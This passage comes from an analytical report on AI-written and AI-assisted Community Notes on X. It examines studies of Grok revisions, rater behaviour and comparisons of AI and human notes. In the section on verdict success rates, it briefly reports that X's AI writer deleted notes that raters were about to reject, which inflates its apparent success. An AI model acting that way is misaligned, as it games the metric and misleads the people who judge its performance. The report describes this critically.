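The final version is a fairer comparison, but X's rules for replacing notes create a similar problem. Suppose every version deserves a score of 0.2, and luck gives half of them 0.1 and the other half 0.3. If Grok rewrites only those with 0.1, their next versions will average 0.2. Revision will seem to have added 0.1, although the new text is no better. The researchers found that notes with low scores gained the most. They attribute this to worse notes having more room to improve, which is probably part of the reason, but luck would produce the same pattern.

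Some kinds of suggestion were associated with larger gains in a note's score, but only 285 revisions, about 3% of the total, had both an adopted suggestion and a score before and after. Among these, adopting a challenge to a claim was associated with an extra gain of 0.085, about a fifth of the 0.40 that a note needs to become Helpful. The extra gain was 0.081 for edits to wording and 0.086 for comments on the rules or the need for a note. Criticisms of sources and requests for context showed no clear effect, and neither did including a link or other checkable detail.

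If these estimates are right, raters rewarded better wording about as much as revisions that addressed a factual challenge. They gave no clear reward for better sources, although Grok adopted criticisms of sources more readily than other suggestions. Training a model on such ratings would do little to make it favor the more useful corrections. Engadget reported that Keith Coleman of X sees the feature partly as a way to make models smarter through continuous learning.

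Nobody also tested what Grok would have done without help. News reports and official statements accumulate while a note waits for ratings, so a second attempt may be better even without the suggestions. X could test this by having Grok revise a random half of the notes without seeing the suggestions, then comparing the two halves.

The study also reports higher scores, but not how many notes reached Helpful status because of a revision. A note can improve without reaching that status, as the Los Angeles note did in its later versions.

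### Why few Collaborative Notes appear

Collaborative Notes did much worse than notes written by people or AI alone over the same period.

| Type of note | Reached Helpful status | Average number of raters | Median number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative | 1.8% | 25.7 | 5 |
| AI-written | 14.1% | 33.1 | 12 |
| Human-written | 9.0% | 75.6 | 23 |

Between about 190 and 345 Collaborative Notes became Helpful in three months, depending on whether the 1.8% refers to posts or versions. The Community Writer had ten times as many Helpful notes as the higher estimate in four weeks.

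Much of this is because the median Collaborative Note had only five raters. A note usually needs ten to be rated Helpful, so at least half of Collaborative Notes never had a realistic chance of that status. The rater counts also include everyone who rated any version of a note. If six people rate the first version and six others rate the second, the note has twelve raters, but neither version has ten ratings.

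Among notes with at least two versions, only 40.9% of the people who rated the first version also rated the second, and only 21.7% rated the fifth. The Washington team suggests notifying earlier raters of new versions and carrying some of their ratings forward. X could use ratings from people who had rated both versions to estimate how much opinion had shifted, then adjust the other ratings to match. This would save effort, but it would also count a rater's approval of one text towards another they had never read.

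When the feature launched, Social Media Today expected AI drafts to get notes onto posts sooner, while Clubic worried that volunteers would be overwhelmed by plausible but false corrections. So far, the notes that receive a verdict have taken longer than ordinary ones because each revision adds a delay. Nobody has measured how many drafts are false. Volunteers have ignored most drafts, so faster writing has not helped the whole process much.

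The low success rate may partly reflect which posts received Collaborative Notes, not just the method. Of these posts, 76.5% had no ordinary note proposed by a person or an AI writer. Top writers may write their own notes on clear cases and ask Grok for help with obscure or difficult ones, and some of the posts may not have needed a note at all. To compare the methods properly, researchers would have to look at posts of similar difficulty and reach.

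The feature seems to add some coverage. In the same figures, 65.9% of posts with a Helpful Collaborative Note had no other Helpful note. Some of these posts might have received one later without the Collaborative Note, but this is still the best argument for continuing the experiment.

### Feedback from an AI and from a partner

Two laboratory experiments also tested revision. In both, a person wrote the first draft, and separate groups of Democrats and Republicans judged the results.

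In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025) asked 893 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans to write a note on a political post. GPT-4 then responded with an argument against the note, support for it or a neutral restatement. About half of the participants were told that a human expert had written the response. All participants then revised their notes, and 1,354 other people rated the original and revised notes from 0 to 10.

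Raters were more likely to judge a revised note as improved the more it resembled GPT-4's feedback. In Mohammadi and Yasseri's model, a rise of 0.1 in the similarity score increased the odds of improvement by about 43% with Democratic raters and 28% with Republican raters. Participants used counterarguments less than supportive feedback, but those who did use them tended to improve their notes. The link between using feedback and improvement was considerably stronger for counterarguments than for support among Republican raters, but almost the same for both among Democratic raters.

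Mohammadi and Yasseri interpret similarity as engagement, and conclude that arguing with an AI made people think harder. That may be true, but a participant could get the same score by copying GPT-4's phrases. In one of their examples, a writer kept the original position, borrowed wording from the feedback and received higher ratings. Raters may simply have liked GPT-4's prose. Participants also chose how much of the feedback to use, and people who revise carefully would probably improve their notes anyway. Labelling the feedback as AI-generated made no significant difference to how much of it people used.

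*The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) studied feedback from another person. In the summer of 2023, 432 paid participants each wrote a note on one of 40 political posts, then discussed it with a partner in an online chat and agreed on a joint version. Three doctoral students from outside the United States, acting as experts, rated the individual notes 2.9 out of 10 on average and the joint notes 3.4, a gain of about 17%. The gain was smaller when ordinary Americans rated the notes, and it was statistically significant only among Republicans.

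Half or more of this gain could depend on what partners knew about each other. The experts' rating rose by 0.76 points when partners didn't see each other's party, but by only 0.16 when they did. Mixed pairs also improved notes on Republican posts more than pairs of Republicans did, although the mix made no clear difference on Democratic posts. These results support one part of X's design, in which contributors to a Collaborative Note work under aliases and send their suggestions to Grok, so they can influence the same text without seeing each other's party.

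Juncosa and colleagues required the pairs to agree and discarded those that failed to or stopped talking, so the experiment left out the kind of deadlock that blocked the Los Angeles notes. The pairs also always wrote the joint note second, so part of the 17% may come from repeating the task. The comparison of versions on X has the same problem.

Each partner formed a view of the post before reading anyone else's note. Contributors to a Collaborative Note usually start with Grok's draft, so they may correct its details without asking whether its main claim is right. X could test this by asking some contributors what they think of the post before showing them the draft.

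Neither experiment checked whether the notes were true. The experts, like the other raters, judged helpfulness, so the results are more informative about how to write a note that people like than about how to catch a mistake.

### Judging a draft after helping to write it

On X, a contributor can suggest a change, be notified that Grok has adopted it, and then rate the new version. People tend to think well of their own ideas, so they may approve the note too easily. Someone whose suggestion Grok rejected may rate it too harshly.

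Each version gets so few ratings that one rater can change whether a note passes the threshold. For a note with ten ratings and a helpfulness score of 0.35, changing one rating from not helpful to helpful adds 1 ÷ 10.15, or about 0.10, if everything else in the scoring formula stays fixed. This raises the score to 0.45, above the threshold of 0.40.

That change might be reasonable. The contributor who found the local newspaper's report knows more about the flood photograph than someone who has just come across the note, and can immediately tell whether Grok used the report correctly. For the same reason, scientific journals often send a revised paper back to the reviewers who asked for the changes. Excluding these contributors would protect independence, but it would also remove informed raters from notes that already have too few.

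Showing each version to a new group of raters gives a false note more chances to reach Helpful status. If the chance is 2% for each version, it rises to 13% over seven versions. The person who noticed the error in the first version may not be there to reject the seventh, and smoother wording may hide the error from everyone else.

According to the Washington team, 83.3% of the people who take part had earned the right to write notes. They had given an average of 936 ratings each, compared with 252 for raters of other notes, and were more sharply divided into two political camps. Suggestions from very active raters were associated with larger gains in a note's score, while those from raters at the political extremes were associated with smaller gains.

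The published data links each anonymous contributor's suggestions to their ratings, so researchers could check whether people rate notes more leniently after Grok adopts their suggestions. They could compare how these contributors rate the next version with how others rate it, including people who made a similar suggestion that Grok rejected. Fact-checking the same versions would show whether the contributors who helped with a note were approving real corrections or just their own wording.

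## A three-month field trial of one AI writer

Contributors to a Collaborative Note often judge text that they helped to shape, whereas raters of an ordinary AI note did not help write it and can compare it with any note a person has written on the same post. Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran their own AI writer on X from 1 November 2025 to 31 January 2026 to see how raters would judge its notes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* reports that the AI writer wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 raters gave the AI and human notes 108,169 ratings in total.

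The human notes covered only 814 of the posts. The AI writer had no human competitor on the other 783, so Li and Bakker repeated their main analyses on the 814 alone and got much the same results.

Both researchers had worked with X's staff on the 2025 proposal for AI note writers, and in this trial they evaluated a system they had built. They have published the system's code and prompts, so a sceptic could repeat the work using X's public ratings.

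### How the AI writer worked

The system took posts that readers had flagged and gave each one to Grok-4-fast, along with the post's images or video thumbnails and any post it was quoting or answering. Grok searched the web and X for evidence and was told to use outlets from the left, centre and right. It also had to work out who had written the post and how people were reacting in the replies, since many laughing replies suggest that the post is a joke.

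OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then used this research to decide whether the post needed a note and whether there was enough evidence to write one. It was instructed not to write a note when unsure. Notes had to be under 280 characters and cite at least one of Grok's sources. Automated checks tested each draft's links, length and ClaimOpinion score. No person was involved in any of these steps, whereas DiResta reads every draft before her bot submits it.

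The prompt told GPT-5-mini not to invent facts. It also asked for notes that would be "approved helpful by people with different viewpoints", which is close to what the trial measured.

People sometimes found enough evidence to satisfy raters when the AI writer had not. Of the posts on which the AI writer had found too little evidence, 45.1% later received a human note and 12.2% received one that became Helpful. Other AI writers wrote notes that became Helpful on only 2.2% of these posts, although they attempted far fewer. People wrote notes on 94% of the sports posts in this group and 73% of those about AI-generated content, but on only 33% of the political ones.

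The AI writer was somewhat more reliable when it decided that a post needed no note. People wrote notes on 38.6% of those posts, but only 7.8% of the posts ended up with one rated Helpful.

### Late notes and missing ratings

On the simplest measure, people did better than the machine.

| Outcome | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Became Helpful | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Became Not Helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
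| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Median time to Helpful status | 7.4 hours | 5.9 hours |
| Average helpfulness score | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The results in the third row are the reason to distrust those in the first. The AI writer had to wait for readers to flag a post, so many of the contributors who would ever see the post had already scrolled past it by the time the note arrived. The scoring formula also pulls scores based on few ratings towards zero.

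Part of the gap appears to come from notes that few people rated. Every note that became Helpful in the trial had at least ten ratings, but about 30% of the AI notes and 14% of the human ones never received that many. Excluding those notes raises the Helpful shares to 18.7% for the AI and 20.9% for people, which removes more than half of the original gap.

With a minimum of 30 ratings, the shares are 27.9% and 27.0%, too close to tell apart. The AI's notes were still much less likely to be rejected, at 0.6% against 4.6%. But a high minimum partly selects for notes that have already succeeded, because once a note becomes Helpful, everyone on X can see it and more contributors may rate it. The minimum also excludes 58% of the AI notes but only 36% of the human ones, and the remaining notes are probably on the most widely seen posts.

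Li and Bakker therefore also matched notes by time. They kept only cases where a person had written a note on the same post within an hour of the AI writer, which left 190 AI notes and 215 human ones. The median number of ratings was 54 for the AI notes and 57 for the human notes, and the Helpful shares were 21.6% and 22.8%. This is good evidence that the AI notes were short of ratings because they were late, not because contributors avoided notes with an AI label. However, only 12% of the AI notes had a human note close enough in time to match.

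By June 2026, X's own Community Writer usually submitted its note first, so a raw comparison from that month could be biased toward the machine for the same reason that the raw figures from this trial are biased toward people. Miller and colleagues tried to correct for exposure by requiring a minimum number of ratings, but this has the same weakness as the filter above.

### What individual raters thought

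Even a single rating is evidence of what one person thought of a note, so Li and Bakker built a statistical model of the individual ratings, using X's scale from 0 to 1. The model estimates how much higher a rater with a given viewpoint would rate an AI note than a human one, after allowing for lenient raters and for differences in quality between notes.

The advantage of the AI notes was 0.104 for a rater in the political centre. The project's web page describes this as a rise of 10 percentage points in the probability of a helpful rating, which is nearly right because few raters chose the middle option. The advantage was 0.096 on the 814 posts that had both kinds of note.

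Late notes could still distort this comparison if people who rate a post's notes late are harsher than those who rate early. Ratings of human notes did become slightly less positive as the notes aged. But when the model also took account of the hours between a note's creation and each rating, the advantage in the centre was 0.105, practically unchanged. In this version, the advantage depends on the rater factor f, which is negative on the left and positive on the right:

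AI advantage = 0.105 − 0.087f − 0.191f²

For a moderately left-wing rater (f = −0.5), this gives an advantage of 0.101, almost the same as in the centre. For a rater equally far to the right (f = +0.5), it gives only 0.014. The advantage disappears at about +0.55 on the right, but not until −1.0 on the left. Beyond those points the model predicts that raters will prefer human notes, but the ends of the curve depend heavily on its assumed shape.

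The simple averages show the same pattern less sharply.

| Raters | AI notes: helpful | Human notes: helpful | AI notes: not helpful | Human notes: not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 28.7% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 28.6% |

The AI writer's choice of sources may partly explain why raters on the right were less impressed. It cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, the BBC in 4.2% and Snopes in 3.9%, while people cited each of them in less than 2%. People cited posts on X more often, in 18.7% of their notes compared with 4.2% of the AI's. Raters who distrust the established press would find the AI's links less useful. But the trial didn't test this explanation, and the strongest partisans on either side may simply dislike corrections of their own camp, whoever writes them.

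The AI's style seems to explain only a small part of its advantage with raters. When Li and Bakker adjusted for length, reading difficulty, number of links, emotional tone and toxicity, the advantage fell only from 0.104 to 0.088. Abusive language lowered ratings slightly. Human notes with more links got better ratings, but the number of links made almost no difference for AI notes. Raters can see how many links a note has without opening any, so the pattern among human notes is as consistent with a quick glance as with careful reading.

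The differences between subjects are more encouraging, because they suggest that raters care about more than smooth prose. The AI's advantage was largest on health (0.170) and on conspiracy theories and pseudoscience (0.145), where good sources are plentiful. It was 0.113 on politics and 0.031 on AI-generated images and videos, which the AI writer had no tool for detecting. That last figure is indistinguishable from zero. If raters had cared only about smooth prose, they should have preferred the AI's notes on these images and videos about as strongly as its notes on health. These estimates have wide margins of error, and Li and Bakker call them exploratory.

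### Rescoring with the same raters

X uses helpfulness scores, not individual ratings, to decide which notes to display, so Li and Bakker also compared those scores. To make the comparison fair, they recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post.

Suppose our flood photograph has a human note with 60 ratings and an AI note with 20, and 15 people rated both. The new scores use only those 15 people's ratings of each note, so neither note can gain from having more raters or friendlier ones.

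Across 663 posts, the AI notes averaged 0.21 on the new scores and the human notes 0.18, a statistically significant difference. The raters who remained were about as lenient as raters in general and had a similar spread of viewpoints. But they may be unusually diligent, since they rated every note on the post.

A difference of 0.03 would change the outcome only for notes already close to the threshold for Helpful status. The comparison also depends on how posts are weighted. In a separate analysis, Li and Bakker used X's own scores, without equalising the raters, to compare each AI note with each human note on the same post. The AI note scored higher in 52.3% of 1,020 pairs. But posts with more human notes supplied more pairs, and when every post had equal weight, the AI's share fell to 46.4%. Neither figure is clearly different from an even split.

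The fall implies that the AI did better on posts where it faced several human notes than on posts where it faced one. That could happen if contributors keep adding notes because the existing ones are poor. But readers need only one good note. An AI note can be better than the average of five human notes and still be worse than the best of them, which readers would otherwise have seen.

Later work has tended to summarise the trial using averages. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* cites it as early evidence that AI writers can outperform the average human note writer, and Miller and colleagues say that the AI's notes beat human averages once exposure is taken into account. Both descriptions are fair, but the trial tested only one AI writer, and Li and Bakker caution that others may have different strengths. The trial also did not compare the AI with X's top writers as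 a separate group.

The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate human notes from AI ones. Of the notes that people submitted, 2.6% cited Grok's account on X, and other people may have used a chatbot to research or draft a note without leaving a trace.

### When one person rated both notes

The trial's most useful evidence on rubber-stamping comes from the 10,345 raters who judged both an AI note and a human note on the same post. They made 21,978 such comparisons.

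| Result of the comparison | Share |
|---|---|
| Same rating for both notes | 71.0% |
| AI note rated higher | 15.8% |
| Human note rated higher | 13.2% |

Much of the 71.0% follows from how often raters mark notes helpful, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that most raters weren't distinguishing between the notes. On average across the three groups of raters in the earlier table, they marked AI notes helpful about 81% of the time and human notes about 71% of the time. Two unrelated ratings with those odds would match in about 61% of cases, nearly always because both were "helpful". The observed share is only ten points higher.

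Those extra matches have several possible explanations, and a matching pair of ratings isn't enough to distinguish them. Two notes on one post often make the same correction from similar sources, so a careful rater would have good reason to approve both. A rater who thinks the post is accurate would reject both. Someone who approves every note indiscriminately would also give the same rating twice.

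The remaining 29.0% are more informative because the rater treated the notes differently. In 13.2% of all comparisons, or about 2,900 cases, the rater gave the AI note the lower rating, so those raters were not approving every AI note they saw.

Among the people who had a preference, 54.4% favoured the AI note. This majority is larger than chance would produce, but it is narrow, and it makes the AI's advantage look more modest than the group averages do. If a large group of raters had approved AI notes automatically while examining human notes properly, the result should have been more lopsided. The figures could easily include a small group of such raters.

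### Complaints about unnecessary notes

In their tags, raters credited the AI notes with more neutral language and better sources than human notes. They also more often tagged AI notes as not needed (36.6% against 25.7% for human notes), but tagged both as incorrect about equally often (24.0% against 22.6%).

Many of the "not needed" tags were on notes where the AI writer had taken a joke or an opinion literally. For example, someone might joke after a bad week that Monday has been abolished by law. A note citing the relevant statutes would be accurate, neutral and well sourced, but readers would rightly find it absurd. The AI writer had instructions to look for satire and to read the replies for clues, but still made this kind of mistake. Human raters caught it because they understood how other people would read the post. Li and colleagues had predicted in 2025 that this would be one of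 the strengths of human contributors, though they had note writers in mind.

These percentages are too high to be shares of all ratings, since even right-leaning raters marked AI notes not helpful only 23.7% of the time. If they are shares of the unfavourable ratings, we can combine them with the averages from the earlier table, which are about 16 unfavourable ratings per 100 for AI notes and 25 per 100 for human notes.

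| Complaint | Per 100 ratings of AI notes | Per 100 ratings of human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Note not needed | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Incorrect information | 3.9 | 5.7 |

On this rough estimate, raters called AI notes unnecessary about as often as human notes. This complaint stands out because raters had fewer other complaints about the AI notes, including fewer about factual errors.

A rater who rejects a note for misreading a joke has thought about the note, but may not have opened a source. "Not needed" tags are therefore good evidence that raters consider whether a correction makes sense, but little evidence of whether they would notice a wrong date or a misquoted study.

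### Why approval doesn't show that the notes were true

An "incorrect" tag is more relevant to factual checking, but it records a rater's claim, which may be wrong. One rater may use the tag after opening the source and finding that it contradicts the note, while another may use it on an accurate note about a favourite politician. Telling these cases apart would require checking the notes, which nobody did in the trial. Similar rates of "incorrect" tags on AI and human notes would be reassuring if raters spotted errors equally easily in both. If the AI's errors were harder to spot, it could make more of them and still have a similar rate.

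The AI label on the rating form may also have affected the ratings. Some people dislike AI notes on principle, as the suggestions on Collaborative Notes showed, and may have rated them lower. Others may trust a machine to be neutral, and may have seen the language as neutral partly because they expected it to be. The trial can't measure either effect because no group of raters saw the same notes without the label. If dislike of AI had the stronger effect, the notes were better than their ratings suggest.

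Ratings also measure helpfulness, and Li and Bakker describe Community Notes as putting consensus between people of different views ahead of accuracy alone. *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?*, a version of the study for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a setting in which "success depends on acceptance across disagreement". The AI writer did well by that standard, but its advantage of 0.104 would have been the same even if 5% of its notes had contained an error that no rater noticed.

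Journalists who did check AI notes on X found false ones. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed note on an MSNBC video of large crowds at the No Kings protests in Boston in October 2025. The note wrongly said the video was from 2017. It was never rated Helpful, so the rating system didn't show it to ordinary readers. But contributors can see proposed notes, and screenshots of this one spread. Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post he later deleted, and people publicly accused MSNBC of manipulation.

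Even here, we can't tell whether raters found the mistake, since the note may have stayed hidden for lack of ratings or agreement. We also can't tell whether raters found mistakes in the trial's 1,403 AI notes that never became Helpful, or whether they missed any in the 211 that did.

Researchers could answer both questions with existing material, since X publishes proposed notes as well as displayed ones. Independent fact-checkers could take a random sample of the AI and human notes from the trial, without knowing who wrote which, and open every source. If false notes became Helpful about as often as true ones with a similar number of ratings, the raters' preferences had little to do with the facts. If false notes mostly failed and received far more "incorrect" tags than true ones, that would be direct evidence that some raters were checking the facts.

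## Seven months of ratings on AI notes

The three-month trial tested one AI writer. Spence Purnell's study for the R Street Institute covered all the AI writers, using the public data X had released by 23 March 2026. Purnell found 24 AI accounts that had written 31,464 notes since September 2025, and compared those notes with the 392,451 that people wrote over the same seven months.

| Status in March 2026 | AI notes | Human notes |
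|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 5,673 (18.0%) | 35,118 (8.9%) |
| Not Helpful | 718 (2.3%) | 16,130 (4.1%) |
| Needs More Ratings | 22,499 (71.5%) | 312,137 (79.5%) |
| No status yet | 2,574 (8.2%) | 29,066 (7.4%) |

AI notes reached Helpful status twice as often as human notes, and raters rejected AI notes about half as often. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, which covers February to May 2026, shows a smaller gap in the same direction.

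R Street announced its results with a headline that AI note writers "outperform humans". That may well be true, but AI notes would also have a high approval rate if raters approved them without checking. Such raters would approve every AI writer's notes about equally, rarely reject any, and show no clear pattern in their reasons when they did. The public data allows a rough test of each point.

### What the verdict success rate leaves out

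Purnell's main measure of quality is the verdict success rate, the share of notes with a final verdict that raters judged Helpful:

AI notes: 5,673 ÷ (5,673 + 718) = 88.8%

Human notes: 35,118 ÷ (35,118 + 16,130) = 68.5%

This avoids counting a note as a failure just because nobody rated it. But it covers only 20% of the AI notes and 13% of the human ones, and many of the others had plenty of readers. R Street Institute divided the undecided AI notes into 7,040 that had too few ratings and a remainder that X's gate against politically divisive notes had blocked. The remainder comes to about 15,460 notes, more than twice the number with a verdict. If we count those as unsuccessful too, the AI success rate is:

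5,673 ÷ (5,673 + 718 + 15,459) = 26%

The study doesn't divide the undecided human notes in the same way, so we can't recalculate the gap between AI writers and people.

The difference between 88.8% and 26% also affects a forecast in the study. Purnell applied each AI account's verdict success rate to its notes with too few ratings, and estimated that 6,193 of the 7,040 would become Helpful if enough people rated them. This assumes that none of the notes would divide raters. At the 26% rate of the AI notes that raters had already considered, only about 1,830 would become Helpful.

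A writer can also raise its verdict success rate by deleting notes that raters are about to reject, as X's own AI writer was doing by June 2026. A writer with 90 Helpful notes and 30 rejected ones would have a rate of 75%, but deleting 20 of the 30 before raters rejected them would raise it to 90%. The effect on R Street's figures depends on how many of the 24 accounts were already deleting notes this way.

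The human rate isn't stable either. Miller and colleagues report that 10.4% of human-written notes were rated Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful, which implies a verdict success rate of about 54% in June 2026, well below R Street's 68.5%. People probably didn't get that much worse at writing notes in a few months. AI writers may have taken more of the easy posts. The June notes were also only weeks old, and Not Helpful verdicts tend to come first because they take fewer ratings.

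### Differences between AI accounts

The seven largest AI accounts in R Street Institute's data each wrote more than 2,000 notes, and all had verdict success rates above 86%. Two small AI accounts fell below the human average, with rates of 31.6% for one that wrote 101 notes and 46.2% for one that wrote 217. These low rates suggest that the high ones weren't simply the result of careless approval.

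These percentages are based on few verdicts. If one in five of the smaller account's notes got a verdict, as with AI notes generally, it had about 20 verdicts. Six Helpful notes out of 19, for example, would give 31.6%. Even so, a result that low would almost never happen by chance if raters approved this account's notes as readily as other AI notes.

Raters therefore did not approve every note with an AI label. However, the two accounts wrote only 1% of all AI notes, and their success rates don't show what was wrong with the notes. Raters may have found factual errors or disliked the tone.

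The Tow Center at Columbia University had noticed similar differences a few months earlier. Its analysis, which CJR published in November 2025, found that raters judged AI notes helpful about as often as human notes overall, but favoured some bots much more than others. It concluded that quality depends heavily on how the developer designs the bot.

X's daily quotas make the average hit rate for AI notes look better than that of the typical AI account. Suppose a good bot gets 200 verdicts, 180 of them Helpful, while a poor bot with a small quota gets ten, four of them Helpful. Their hit rates are 90% and 40%, but their combined rate is 88%, because the quota keeps the poor bot from contributing many notes. X doesn't limit human writers by hit rate, so weak human writers count for more in the human average.

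Purnell recommends that X suspend AI accounts that consistently underperform. The quota already goes some way towards this.

### How often raters said no

R Street Institute also counted 1.7 million ratings of AI notes and 31.9 million ratings of human notes. Raters marked AI notes not helpful in 31.8% of cases and human notes in 35.3%. They marked AI notes helpful in 66.0% of cases and human notes in 62.8%.

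This difference is small compared with the difference in Helpful status. Disputed notes tend to attract the most ratings, so they strongly affect these percentages. A note's status also depends on which raters approve of it, and AI notes may have had more support from both political camps.

AI notes received more than half a million negative ratings, so raters didn't approve everything, but a careless minority could still have approved notes without examining them. Suppose raters who examine AI notes properly would reject 35.3% of them, the same share as for human notes. If one rating in ten was an automatic approval, the overall share of negative ratings would fall to 31.8%, which is what the study found.

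The share of automatic approvals could also be higher or lower, depending on how good the notes were. If careful raters would have rejected 45% of AI notes, about 29% of ratings would have to be automatic approvals to bring the overall rejection rate down to 31.8%. If the AI notes were a little better than the human ones, there might be no automatic approvals. We would need an independent check of the notes to tell which is right.

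Purnell acknowledges that he can't tell whether raters judge a note differently when they recognise it as AI-written. He says the data doesn't reveal individual raters' behaviour, but this is overstated, since *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* used X's anonymous rater codes to compare how the same people rated AI and human notes. To isolate the effect of the AI label, X would have to hide it from a random group of raters and see whether they approved fewer notes.

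The monthly figures show no clear sign that raters became less careful as AI notes became more common. AI accounts wrote 1,656 notes in October and 8,109 in February, while the share that became Helpful rose from 18.5% to 19.4%. It fell to 14.4% in March, probably because many of those notes were still waiting for ratings. But developers were changing their bots during this time, so better notes or worse checking could have affected the trend.

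The time to a verdict is less informative. The median was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones, and R Street Institute interprets a decline in the AI figure over the seven months as raters adapting to AI notes. But the time is measured from when the writer submits the note, and most of it probably passes before enough raters come across the note, so it is weak evidence of how long anyone spent reading the note or its sources.

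### Reasons for rejecting AI notes

When raters mark a note not helpful, they can choose one or more reasons. The last two columns below show R Street Institute's percentages multiplied by the share of all ratings that were negative.

| Reason | Negative ratings of AI notes | Negative ratings of human notes | Per 100 ratings of AI notes | Per 100 ratings of human notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note not needed | 50.6% | 42.4% | 16.1 | 15.0 |
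| Missing key points | 46.3% | 49.3% | 14.7 | 17.4 |
| Incorrect | 31.9% | 31.6% | 10.1 | 11.2 |
| Opinion or speculation | 28.4% | 39.2% | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Missing or unreliable sources | 25.3% | 25.5% | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Argumentative or biased | 21.2% | 33.3% | 6.7 | 11.8 |

Raters complained much less about bias and opinion in AI notes than in human notes, and slightly more often called AI notes unnecessary. If they had picked reasons at random, the figures for AI and human notes should have been about the same. Complaints in the field trial followed a similar pattern.

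Many of the rejected AI notes were accurate but irrelevant. One correctly gave a public figure's location as a security conference in Germany, but the post was about the discussion there. Nathan Young, who built one of the first AI note writers, had a similar problem with jokes and rhetorical questions. According to R Street Institute, his bot improved after he gave it a stronger filter for them.

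Raters may also choose "not needed" because they like the post's author and don't want a correction to appear. Researchers could test this in the public data by checking whether raters use the tag more often on notes that correct their own political side.

Every AI note in the data contained a link, so a rater who complained about sources probably objected to the source itself or felt that it didn't cover part of the note. Either objection requires at least a glance at the source. About one in ten ratings also called an AI note incorrect, although some of those raters may have been wrong.

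All these reasons come from people who rejected a note, whereas the concern about rubber-stamping applies to the two-thirds of ratings that were favourable. Raters credited AI notes with good sources in 59.2% of favourable ratings, compared with 53.6% for human notes. A rater could choose that tag after reading the linked article carefully, or in a hurry after seeing only that the link went to Reuters.

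### Why AI notes did well overall but not on the same posts

AI writers work on posts that readers have already flagged or questioned, while people may write notes on any post. The field trial includes human notes on the posts that its AI writer selected, which gives some idea of how much this difference matters.

| Measure | All posts: AI | All posts: human | Trial posts: AI | Trial posts: human |
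|---|---|---|---|---|
| Became Helpful | 18.0% | 8.9% | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Verdict success rate | 88.8% | 68.5% | 92.1% | 81.4% |

Human notes on the trial's posts became Helpful twice as often as human notes in general, and as often as the average AI note in R Street's data. The choice of posts could therefore explain the whole gap in Helpful status and about half of the gap in verdict success, which falls from 20 percentage points to 11. These estimates are rough because the trial covered three of the seven months and only one AI writer.

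The trial's own AI notes reached Helpful status less often than the human notes, largely because they came later and so got fewer ratings. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes existed before the AI writer submitted its note, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*.

In R Street's comparison, AI writers could choose promising posts, and people were not restricted to the same ones. Being able to choose seems to have helped the AI writers more than arriving late hurt them.

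Differences in subject explain less. AI notes were more likely than human notes to become Helpful in every subject that R Street Institute examined, including politics (15.8% against 5.7%), war and conflict (13.2% against 7.1%) and celebrities (22.2% against 11.2%). But Purnell sorted the notes by keywords, and each category contains both easy and hard cases. For example, an AI writer might correct the date of a war photograph while a person disputes who started the war.

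Excluding the human notes that label a post "not misleading", a label AI writers can't use, also makes little difference. Even if none of those notes became Helpful, excluding them would raise the share of human notes that became Helpful only from 8.9% to 10.9%.

Besides having to pass an entry test and filters on drafts, AI notes were longer and had more links than human notes. Their median length was 363 characters, compared with 245 for human notes, and they averaged 2.2 links, compared with 1.4. More sources make a note easier to check, but they can also make it look reliable to someone who doesn't check.

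Finally, the human average includes many beginners. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) ranked writers by how many Helpful notes they had produced since 1 September. An AI account, Zesty Walnut Grackle, came first, with 174 Helpful notes out of 1,143, or 15%. The other nine in the top ten were people, with 564 Helpful notes out of 2,914 between them, or 19%. One of them had 53 Helpful notes out of 69. The AI account came first because it wrote so many notes. The ranking favours people with high success rates, so these nine aren't typical, but they show that the best human writers could do much better than the human average.

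Automated systems may have written some notes in the human group. CJR found an account outside the official AI programme that had written more than 50,000 notes in a year, systematically warning users about deceptive websites. R Street's method would count it as human, because Purnell identified AI writers by how they enrolled. The account probably had little effect on his results, because by Mantzarlis's count no account except Zesty had written more than 486 notes between 1 September and mid-November.

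### Eight accounts and half of the visible notes

The share of visible notes written by AI grew quickly, but the number of accounts responsible stayed small.

| Period | Accounts counted | Share of visible notes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 8 AI accounts | 5–10% a day | Tow Center, in CJR |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 24 AI accounts | 13.9% | R Street Institute |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | 8 AI accounts | 50.3% | Indicator |
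| June 2026 | X's Community Writer, on several accounts | 52% | Miller and colleagues |

Purnell expected AI writers to produce between 10% and 20% of all proposed notes by mid-2026. In June, the Community Writer alone produced 41%.

The number of accounts also overstates the number of independent systems, since one operator can run several. Purnell couldn't determine who ran the 24 accounts in his data. X has since published a list of the accounts its Community Writer has used, so researchers could now check how many of the 24 belonged to X. If several of the seven largest did, their similar success rates would be less surprising. The gap between AI and human notes would also be less certain than Purnell's significance test implies, because the test treats every note as separate evidence.

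Li and Bakker refer readers to *Characterizing AI Fact-Checkers and Their Contributions on Community Notes* by Yilin Gong and Siqi Wu (2026) for a descriptive analysis of all the platform's AI writers.

Having so few operators affects which languages and subjects get notes. Indicator reports that the languages and topics AI contributors cover reflect how their operators set them up. One decision by the developer of an AI writer can affect thousands of notes. Among human volunteers, coverage broadens as more people join, because they bring their own languages and interests.

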